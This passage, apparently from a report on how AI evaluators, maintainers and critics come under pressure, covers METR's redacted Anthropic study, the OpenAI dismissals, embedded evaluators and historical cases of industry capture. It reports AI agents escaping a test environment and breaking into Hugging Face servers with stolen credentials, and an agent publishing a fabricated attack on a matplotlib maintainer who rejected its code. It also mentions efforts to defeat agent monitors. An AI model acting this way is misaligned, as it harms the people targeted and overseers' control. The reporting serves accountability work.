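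That autumn, METR had more control over a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

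Anthropic had a contractual right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had removed material and whether any finding depended significantly on it. METR also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

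Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers go faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, also defended them. He acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, because the best evidence of why a company's research has sped up may also reveal how to speed research up. Even a company with nothing to hide would want to withhold much of that evidence. But a company concealing something embarrassing could give the same reason, and readers would struggle to tell the difference.

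Readers needed the whole study to judge METR's estimate of how much progress had sped up, because the part METR could publish supported a wide range of figures. METR measured progress partly with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. In its main analysis, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmarks, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave a figure of 1.4. METR's overall estimate of about two also rested on the evidence that Anthropic removed. METR's team was not unanimous, and METR said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

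An evaluator could therefore have chosen 1.3 to reassure the public or 2.8 to alarm it without contradicting the published benchmark results. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers who haven't seen that evidence can't argue for a different interpretation, so they can only accept METR's conclusion or discount it by some arbitrary amount. METR wrote that this left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

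A few weeks earlier, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher giving her own views, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should avoid putting readers in this position. She wrote that outsiders will generally have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but should not have to trust its judgment on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which of them are competent, and a company will find it harder to get away with using a friendly one. Cotra thought METR had come fairly close to this ideal in its August report on a break-in by OpenAI's agents, though it had not published its prompts or code.

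Anthropic could make the public less dependent on METR, without helping its competitors, by showing the redacted evidence to a second evaluator or a government institute that had agreed to keep it secret. Most readers would still have to trust someone else's judgement, but anyone who wanted to bias the verdict would have to influence two organisations. If the two disagreed, readers would know that the evidence was open to interpretation.

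### METR's record of disagreeing with Anthropic

If METR were captured, we would expect its reports to favour the companies that give it access. Its finances give it little reason to favour them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organisation accepts no compensation for its risk assessments and model evaluations. Most of its income comes from donors, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. AISI is one of METR's donors, so agreement between the two is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected evaluators.

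METR has also publicly criticised Anthropic's work. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In a review published in May, METR judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought too small and poorly worded to reveal much about the risk, and Anthropic had wrongly counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see its original objections.

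The second disagreement came in November. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In a private version that METR also saw, Anthropic was less sure and called it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

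An evaluator without access could not have made this criticism, because it depended on comparing what Anthropic wrote privately with what it published. Close cooperation with a developer can therefore produce unwelcome findings as well as suppress them. METR has also found weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

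These disagreements are good evidence that METR does not simply repeat what Anthropic wants to hear, but they do not rule out subtler influence. Both times, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. Its objections concerned the supporting argument in May and the threshold in November. METR may well have been right to agree, and in May it cited its own evaluations as part of the reason. But the overall verdict is what most readers will remember and what a developer would most want to influence.

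The November finding also suited Anthropic in some ways. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. The finding that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before supported that argument. It might also have impressed customers, which fits Leicht's observation that alarming results can serve as advertising.

METR gets free use of developers' models, and in the November study it used most of Anthropic's free tokens to analyse data. With $71 million in new commitments, METR could probably afford to pay for much of this use. But only the developers can provide their unreleased models and interviews with their staff. METR lists 15 reports on particular models from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of them produced in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, families of Chinese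 models that anyone can download. METR notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Job prospects also link evaluators to developers. A member of METR's team on the November study had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the same conflict reviewed that person's work. METR went further than the Evaluator Forum's standard, which, as Bak-Coleman described it, did not cover pending job offers. But developers and evaluation organizations recruit from the same small pool of experts, and an evaluator who hopes for an offer from a developer may have nothing to disclose yet.

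### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to explain what the company's records mean. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of whether such employees risk their jobs.

In July, OpenAI revealed a security incident in which a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. Mikita Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the incident, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager on its safety team. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed all three.

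OpenAI said at the time that the researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures and had broken the trust essential to its work. On 9 October it added that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. It did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident, and it has not said what the violations were.

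The three researchers gave different accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. According to Korbak, OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

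Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department never completed the request. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. The researchers said he had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

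In a joint letter published on 8 October, they denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to *The Information*, a technology publication, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They wrote that the abrupt dismissals had made other employees afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

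The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not supported its allegations with details, though employers often keep such details private. Korbak's account of what OpenAI told him has no written confirmation, and Wang reports a reason unrelated to outside evaluators. Both sides could be partly right, since Korbak might have broken a rule on handling information while trying to help METR do its work.

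Whichever account is right, employees who do not know what Korbak did wrong cannot easily tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, so the cautious response is to say less. This could weaken an evaluation even if OpenAI never pressured the evaluator, and the evaluator might not notice, because it would not know what its contacts had left out.

OpenAI has continued to work with METR, despite fears that it would stop. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week attempt to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and in November OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR. Whether OpenAI has limited outside evaluators' access is more debatable.

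### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access close to an employee's. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research concluded that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. But some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is training the model or using it internally, as the Hugging Face incident did. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model.

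Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to have independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise for his company on 12 September. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord's wording is looser than those pledges because a company could work with an outside auditor without giving it much access.

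Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It had begun to give a METR team employee-like access, and METR would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the METR team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, on company hardware and in company offices. According to the article's headline, Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the team's risk analysis.

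This is close to what Anthropic pledged. But the study of research acceleration, which was under way at the time, shows how much power a company can keep without a veto. Anthropic could decline individual requests for information, although METR said the access exceeded its expectations. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and improving safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR did not test the unreleased models itself, though it had not asked to. Anthropic could not block the report, but its redactions removed most of the best evidence.

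On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had signed agreements with four organisations. Three of them also assess AI models for a wider public. The fourth, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements in more detail.

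| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would detect it | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then probably its monitoring system | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
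| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |

These arrangements fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives the assessors access to some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. An employee on the safety team would not normally have to leave after six weeks or stick to one training run. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, and notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly does fulfil the accord, and praises OpenAI for choosing credible partners without being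 forced to.

Apollo Research has accepted less access than it said in September was necessary for meaningful testing. It presents the arrangement as a pilot towards embedded evaluations, and it may get more access later by proving useful now. This is a reasonable strategy, but it also shows how little bargaining power evaluators have, since OpenAI could have gone ahead with the other three evaluators if Apollo Research had refused.

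Companies have some good reasons to limit access. Outsiders with an employee's permissions could lose valuable secrets through carelessness or theft, and attackers do target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year, though it believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. Working on site with the company's own equipment reduces this risk, but it could let the company see which files an assessor opens.

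Anthropic and OpenAI each chose their own assessors, an arrangement that seems to have encouraged leniency among pollution auditors and vehicle inspectors. The first assessors they chose do not look lenient. METR had already criticised Anthropic's risk reports, and Apollo Research's earlier work with OpenAI showed that OpenAI's models could increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions. But respected evaluators lend credibility to a new programme, and a company will need them less once the public is used to the programme. The announcements do not prevent either company from choosing more lenient assessors next year.

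Anthropic says evaluators should be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they assess and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard. Operational independence is harder for any evaluator whose work requires access that only the company can give. OpenAI has rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. Goodfire has a more unusual conflict. According to Mowshowitz, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the idea down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI might still become a buyer, so it has a great deal to offer Goodfire as its assessor.

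OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research are clearly better than the contracts OpenAI published a year earlier. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research may describe the conditions and limits of its work, and explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. But the ban on removing findings for being unfavourable will be hard to enforce, because information about a company's failures is often confidential too. If a monitoring system missed a dangerous action, for example, OpenAI could reasonably object to publishing details that would help others evade the system, and might also welcome a reason to keep the failure out of the report.

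Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo Research can report this if it can verify it in the logs. If it can't, and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research can say only that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company control whether Apollo Research can publish facts that only OpenAI's employees know. After the October dismissals, those employees may be less inclined to mention such facts.

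## Cases of pressure on journalists, critics and volunteer maintainers

METR risks losing access when it annoys a developer, but it has donors and colleagues to fall back on. Volunteer maintainers, small watchdog groups and individual reporters usually have less support, and anyone who dislikes their judgments can target them personally, as an AI agent appears to have done in one 2026 case.

### An AI agent's attack on a maintainer

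Scott Shambaugh is an engineer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Users download it about 130 million times a month. Anyone can propose a change to its code, and volunteers like Shambaugh decide which to accept. AI-written submissions took up so much of their time that matplotlib began to require a person to take part in each contribution and show that they understood the change.

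In February 2026 an AI agent with an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a change that would make matplotlib slightly faster. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act online with little supervision. Shambaugh rejected the proposal.

In his series of blog posts *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh described how the agent then looked through his past contributions, searched the internet for personal information about him and published an attack of about 1,100 words. The AI Incident Database (2026) reproduces parts of it. The agent accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity, claimed that he was protecting a "little fiefdom", and presented invented details as fact. It then posted a link to the attack in matplotlib's public discussion of the proposal. It later apologised, but left the attack online and went on proposing changes to other projects.

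The agent's operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. The operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software, and claimed to have sent it little more than replies of five to ten words, often telling it to respond however it wanted. The operator also claimed not to have ordered the attack or read it before publication, and to have told the agent to act more professionally only after the agent reported the hostile reaction.

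The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it was right, and not to be an asshole. It contained no instructions to be malicious and none of the usual tricks for getting round a model's safety training. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

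Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. Some of his best evidence is the account's activity log. It shows 59 hours of continuous work that included the rejected proposal, the attack and the apology, and one person could hardly have typed all of that.

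The log is weaker evidence about whose idea the attack was, because the operator could have sent a one-line instruction at any point. Willison (2026) also cautioned that an operator could easily have prompted the attack. Nobody has verified the operator's statement, and its author has an obvious reason to play down their part. Even if the statement is true, a person chose the agent's task, gave it a website to publish on and kept it running for days after the attack.

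The attack did not change Shambaugh's decision. He and the other maintainers later concluded that the gain in speed was too fragile and too dependent on the particular machine, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone. In a March interview with Weiss (2026), published in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, he said that the attack had not bothered him personally and that he was more enthusiastic about volunteering than before. But he thought he had been lucky, because the agent's website identified it as an AI and he knew enough about such systems to be confident that no unhinged person was behind the post. A maintainer who didn't know this might have been frightened into giving in.

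The attack seems to have had more effect on other people. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where the link went directly to its post rather than to his account or the full discussion. This is one person's impression, and people who saw the agent's post first may already have been sympathetic to it. Still, it suggests that an attack could weaken an evaluator without changing any of their verdicts, because the evaluator's influence weight falls if readers trust them less.

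The technology site Ars Technica published an article about the case containing quotations from Shambaugh that he had never written or said. It took the article down and admitted that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations. Nobody there had checked them against his blog, so a publication that many readers trust gave the public a false account of what a maintainer had said. There is no sign that anybody set out to mislead Ars Technica.

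### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

In 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to nonprofits as part of its defence against Elon Musk's lawsuit over its change from a nonprofit structure to a for-profit one. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports at least seven recipients, all of which had criticised OpenAI. It is harder to tell what OpenAI wanted from them than in Shambaugh's case, where the agent was trying to get him to accept one piece of code.

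OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project, a watchdog whose only employee was its founder, Tyler Johnston. The group had helped produce a 50-page report on OpenAI's history and had organised an open letter about the company's restructuring that gathered more than 10,000 signatures. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, an article in The Verge (Field, 2025), reports that OpenAI sent one 15-page subpoena to the organisation and another to Johnston. OpenAI asked who had funded the group, when and how much they had given, and requested all the group's documents and communications about OpenAI's governance. Johnston said he would happily have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him. In practice, he said, the company was asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public he had spoken to about the restructuring.

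Encode, a policy group with three full-time staff, had worked on SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In August 2025, while legislators were still debating the bill, a sheriff's deputy delivered subpoenas from OpenAI to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at dinner. Goldman (2025) reports in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* that OpenAI asked for all of Calvin's private communications about SB 53. Calvin accused the company of using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

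Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had supported Musk in the lawsuit and had not fully disclosed its funding. He said OpenAI wanted to know whether the group was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest, and that subpoenas were a normal way to find out. He later added that the other nonprofits had also seemed to oppose the restructuring and could in theory have had Musk's backing. According to The Decoder, he also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and said it had only submitted comments on how the bill should fit with other standards. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, told The Decoder that the company wanted transparency about who funded the groups and whether those funders held stakes in rival companies.

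The question about funding was fair. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and readers should be able to know who paid for a critic's report, just as they should for an evaluator's. But the explanation doesn't account well for the breadth of the demands. A group's private messages about a safety bill could expose its allies and lobbying strategy while revealing little about whether Musk was paying it. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was hard to see how the requests were relevant to the case. In August, a judge who had earlier allowed OpenAI to gather evidence about Musk's plans for the company said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was asking for.

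Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also objected in public. He wrote in a personal capacity that the subpoenas didn't seem great, and that he was saying so "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career".

The subpoenas burdened both groups. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, but every insurer turned him down, at least one of them citing the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Neither group handed over everything OpenAI had asked for. Encode refused to provide any documents, saying that Musk did not fund it, and Calvin said in October that OpenAI had not responded.

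There is little evidence that the subpoenas reduced criticism of OpenAI, and in the short run they seem to have increased it. Johnston and Calvin went public, former employees joined in and several news organisations covered the story. Calvin waited to publish his full account until California's governor had signed SB 53 in September, because he did not want a quarrel with OpenAI to distract from the bill. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, another recipient, complained that reporters were writing about subpoenas instead of the restructuring.

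The damage to the critics' sources would be harder to detect. The Midas Project's report drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. A former employee who learns that OpenAI has demanded such records may decide not to talk to a watchdog, a reporter or an outside evaluator, even if nobody hands them over.

One way to tell ordinary litigation from an attempt to change an evaluator's judgment is to ask whether a different judgment would have ended the pressure. Shambaugh could probably have satisfied the agent by accepting its code. There is no evidence that OpenAI offered to drop a subpoena if a group softened its criticism. OpenAI also did not pursue every critic. The Tech Oversight Project, which published the 50-page report with the Midas Project, had not reported receiving a subpoena by the time Field wrote. On the public evidence, the subpoenas were aggressive litigation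 that could well have deterred criticism, and OpenAI's intentions remain in dispute.

Fortune (2026) reported that a jury in Oakland rejected Musk's claims against OpenAI in May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, because he had filed them too late. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure, and the verdict has no bearing on whether the company needed the nonprofits' messages.

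### OpenAI's non-disparagement terms

OpenAI had previously restrained criticism by its former staff more directly. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that the company expected departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. If they refused, they risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many were worth far more than their salaries. The terms also forbade them to mention that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, refused to sign and expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth.

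Sam Altman wrote within a day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and never would, that the threat should not have been in the documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and had his signature. Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the promise unless it had been mutual.

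These terms were closer to paying for a favourable judgment than the subpoenas were, because a person's shares explicitly depended on what they said about the company. Former employees are rarely gatekeeper evaluators, but they supply much of what reporters and outside assessors know about how a developer works. A reporter who called five of them and heard no complaints might have concluded that there was nothing to complain about.

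Nobody knows how much criticism the terms prevented. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymously, signed an open letter asking AI companies to give up such agreements. The letter shows that some people had been holding back, though they might have done so without any contract, out of fear for their careers. That fear persists, judging by what the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 wrote about their former colleagues.

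### Political advertising and payments to publishers

AI companies and their investors also spend money on ordinary political advocacy. Fortune (2025) reported in August that a new network of political funds called Leading the Future was putting $100 million towards politicians friendly to AI. Its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Two months later, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that an offshoot, Build American AI, was preparing a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rules instead of state ones.

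Build American AI later advertised that it had more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found from Google's and Meta's records that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements asking people to sign up, or a little over a dollar per supporter. The advertisements urged people to help America's AI industry beat China and keep jobs at home. Neither Build American AI nor Leading the Future addressed Transformer's questions about the campaign. Public First Action, which supports stricter rules, also advertises. It presents itself as an opponent of "Big Tech" and has named only one donor, Anthropic.

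Such a list can influence news coverage even if few people on it care much about the subject. According to Transformer, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase gathered a long list of supporters in an earlier campaign, which made it hard for reporters to write that few voters cared about cryptocurrency without mentioning the company's contrary figures. This is still advocacy aimed at legislators and voters. It gives an evaluator no reason to change a report, though it may change what a minister does with it.

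Licensing deals are different because the money goes to the organisations that employ the reporters. In 2023 OpenAI agreed to pay the Associated Press for access to its archive, and in May 2024 it signed deals with News Corp, The Atlantic and Vox Media. *The Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, reported that the News Corp deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for using OpenAI's technology. These are ordinary commercial contracts for valuable material, but they also give a publisher something to lose if it falls out with OpenAI, much as METR could lose its free use of a developer's models.

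Publishers say the deals do not affect what they print. Vox, for example, discloses its parent company's deal in articles about OpenAI and says its reporting remains editorially independent. Some of the coverage supports this. Field's article on the subpoenas appeared in The Verge, which Vox Media owned, and *The Wall Street Journal* broke the news of the dismissals at OpenAI. But both are prominent stories that an editor would have found hard to ignore. Any influence from a deal would more likely affect a minor story that no rival was pursuing, or how much time an editor gave a reporter to investigate.

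Research on advertising suggests that the effect may depend on the publication. In 2006 Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz found that three American personal finance magazines were more likely to recommend investment funds from companies that had advertised with them, but they found no such pattern in two national American newspapers. Researchers could study licensing similarly, by comparing a publisher's coverage of OpenAI before and after its licensing deal with coverage at similar publishers that had no deal. Publishers that are suing OpenAI, as *The New York Times* has been since December 2023, would not be a neutral comparison, because they have a financial interest in how the public sees the company.

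### The cases nobody reports

Case reports can't show how often people put pressure on evaluators, because only some attempts become public. They are a particularly poor guide to how often pressure works. Shambaugh, Johnston and Calvin all refused to give way and then wrote about it. A maintainer who quietly accepted an agent's code to avoid trouble, or a reporter who dropped a paragraph, would have had little reason to tell anyone.

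Suppose that 100 evaluators come under pressure and 20 give in. If half of those who resist go public but only one in 20 of those who give in does, the public will hear of 40 cases where pressure failed and one where it worked. Pressure will appear to work about 2% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

An anonymous survey of a random sample of maintainers, reporters and evaluators would give a better estimate, particularly if it included people who had recently left such work. It could ask whether anyone had threatened them, offered them something or attacked their reputation, and whether they had changed anything as a result. But it would miss pressure that people did not notice. The forensic psychologists who favoured the side that hired them would mostly have answered no, and an evaluator whom a model had persuaded to dismiss an alarming result might do the same.

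## Historical operations against scientific, technical and standards gatekeepers

People who gave in to pressure rarely report it, but the organisations that applied it often kept records. Lawsuits, leaks and email archives have made some of these records public. Akselrad and Proctor (2026), in *INDRA*, estimate that five decades of American litigation have released hundreds of millions of pages of company documents. A library at the University of California, San Francisco, holds about 150 million of them.

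These records need careful reading. Akselrad and Proctor call them adversarial archives because the companies released them under duress or by court order. Some of their writers expected that a court might later read them. Employees and hired lawyers also had a reason to exaggerate their successes to whoever was paying them.

### The sugar industry's 1967 review

In the 1960s, scientists disagreed about which part of the diet caused heart disease. The British nutritionist John Yudkin blamed sugar, while Ancel Keys in Minnesota and Fredrick Stare and Mark Hegsted at Harvard blamed saturated fat and cholesterol. Most doctors had no time to read all the studies, so they relied on reviews, in which specialists summarised the research.

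Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz reported in 2016 that the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade group, had secretly paid for one of these reviews. Their evidence came from correspondence held by libraries. In 1965 the foundation commissioned Hegsted and two colleagues, including Stare, to write the review for a fee worth about $50,000 in 2016 money. It set the review's objective, supplied articles to include and received drafts. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the review in 1967 without mentioning the foundation. The journal did not then require authors to disclose such funding.

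The review found fat to be the main culprit. *In defense of sugar*, a history of the sugar industry's public relations, reports that the review stressed the uncertainty of the evidence against sugar and overstated the certainty of the evidence against saturated fat. This kind of bias is hard to spot because a reviewer can hold one side's studies to a stricter standard without misreporting any of them. An evaluator of AI systems could do the same by demanding repeat trials only when a result is alarming.

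In the journal *Science* in 2018, the historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer disputed the importance of the payment. They argued that industry funding was normal in nutrition research at the time, and that the Harvard scientists already believed what the review said. On this view, the foundation paid for an opinion the scientists would have given anyway.

Stare's funding history complicates that defence. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* reports that he and Keys had been receiving undisclosed sugar money since 1944. The foundation may therefore have chosen Stare because it knew his views. But two decades of grants could also have helped form those views, or helped make him more prominent than scientists who disagreed, as models of industry influence on science describe. In either case, readers believed that a commissioned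 review was independent.

The effect on public health is uncertain. *The Impact of Free Sugar on Human Health* reports that the fat theory had eclipsed the sugar theory by the 1980s and that low-fat guidelines then spread around the world. Hegsted helped draft dietary advice for the US government in the 1970s. But the fat theory had plenty of other support, and nobody has shown that the guidelines would have been different without this review.

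The foundation also kept some results from doctors. From 1967 to 1971 it paid W.F.R. Pover, of the University of Birmingham, to study rats fed sugar. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia* reports that his results suggested gut bacteria played a part in how sugar raised blood fats. They also hinted at a link between sugar and an enzyme that earlier research had associated with bladder cancer. The foundation ended the project and did not publish the results. Further research might not have confirmed these preliminary findings in rats, but other scientists had no chance to follow them up.

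### Philip Morris's consultants

The sugar industry used scientists it already knew, while the cigarette company Philip Morris developed a method for finding new ones. By the late 1980s, governments were restricting smoking in public places because of evidence that second-hand smoke harmed non-smokers. Philip Morris responded with the Whitecoat project, through which it recruited scientists to dispute this evidence, preferably ones with no previous connection to tobacco.

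In a 1988 memo, an employee of British American Tobacco described a plan for recruiting scientists that Philip Morris had presented to other cigarette companies. Lawyers would ask scientists whether they were interested in indoor air quality, without mentioning tobacco. They would then check the scientists' backgrounds, drop any obvious opponents of smoking, and send the others some research to read, asking for their honest opinion. Suitable candidates would meet Philip Morris only after this.

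This method can work even if every recruit is sincere. If one in ten qualified scientists doubted that second-hand smoke was dangerous, lawyers who approached 200 of them would find about 20 doubters, enough to fill a conference programme.

Philip Morris hoped to use these scientists to reach legislators, officials and medical editors, among others. In 1990 the company's lawyers reported that one consultant was an editor of *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, and that another was advising a committee of the British Parliament. The lawyers were describing their own success to a client, so these claims need independent confirmation. It is also hard to say how much the project delayed smoking restrictions, because bars, restaurants and many smokers opposed them too. The plan became public in 1998, after Minnesota sued the tobacco companies and obtained their internal documents.

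A journal can be a more valuable target than a scientist, because its editor decides which papers to publish and who reviews them. The Disinformation Chronicle's *Monsanto’s Ghostwriting to Influence Science and Media* reports that in 1991 the Tobacco Institute, an industry group, paid Gio Gori $30,077 to write a paper on tobacco smoke. The paper appeared in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, which Gori edited from 2002 to 2009. In Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025), Alexander Kaurov and the historian Naomi Oreskes describe a later study, which found that of the papers on tobacco or nicotine that the journal published between January 2013 and June 2015, 96% had authors with industry ties and none reached a negative conclusion.

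The payment to Gori doesn't prove that he favoured tobacco companies as editor. The companies may have sent their papers to the journal because they expected it to accept them. The journal has since changed editors and stopped considering work supported by tobacco companies.

### The ghostwritten glyphosate review

In 2000 *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. Its named authors, the outside scientists Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans.

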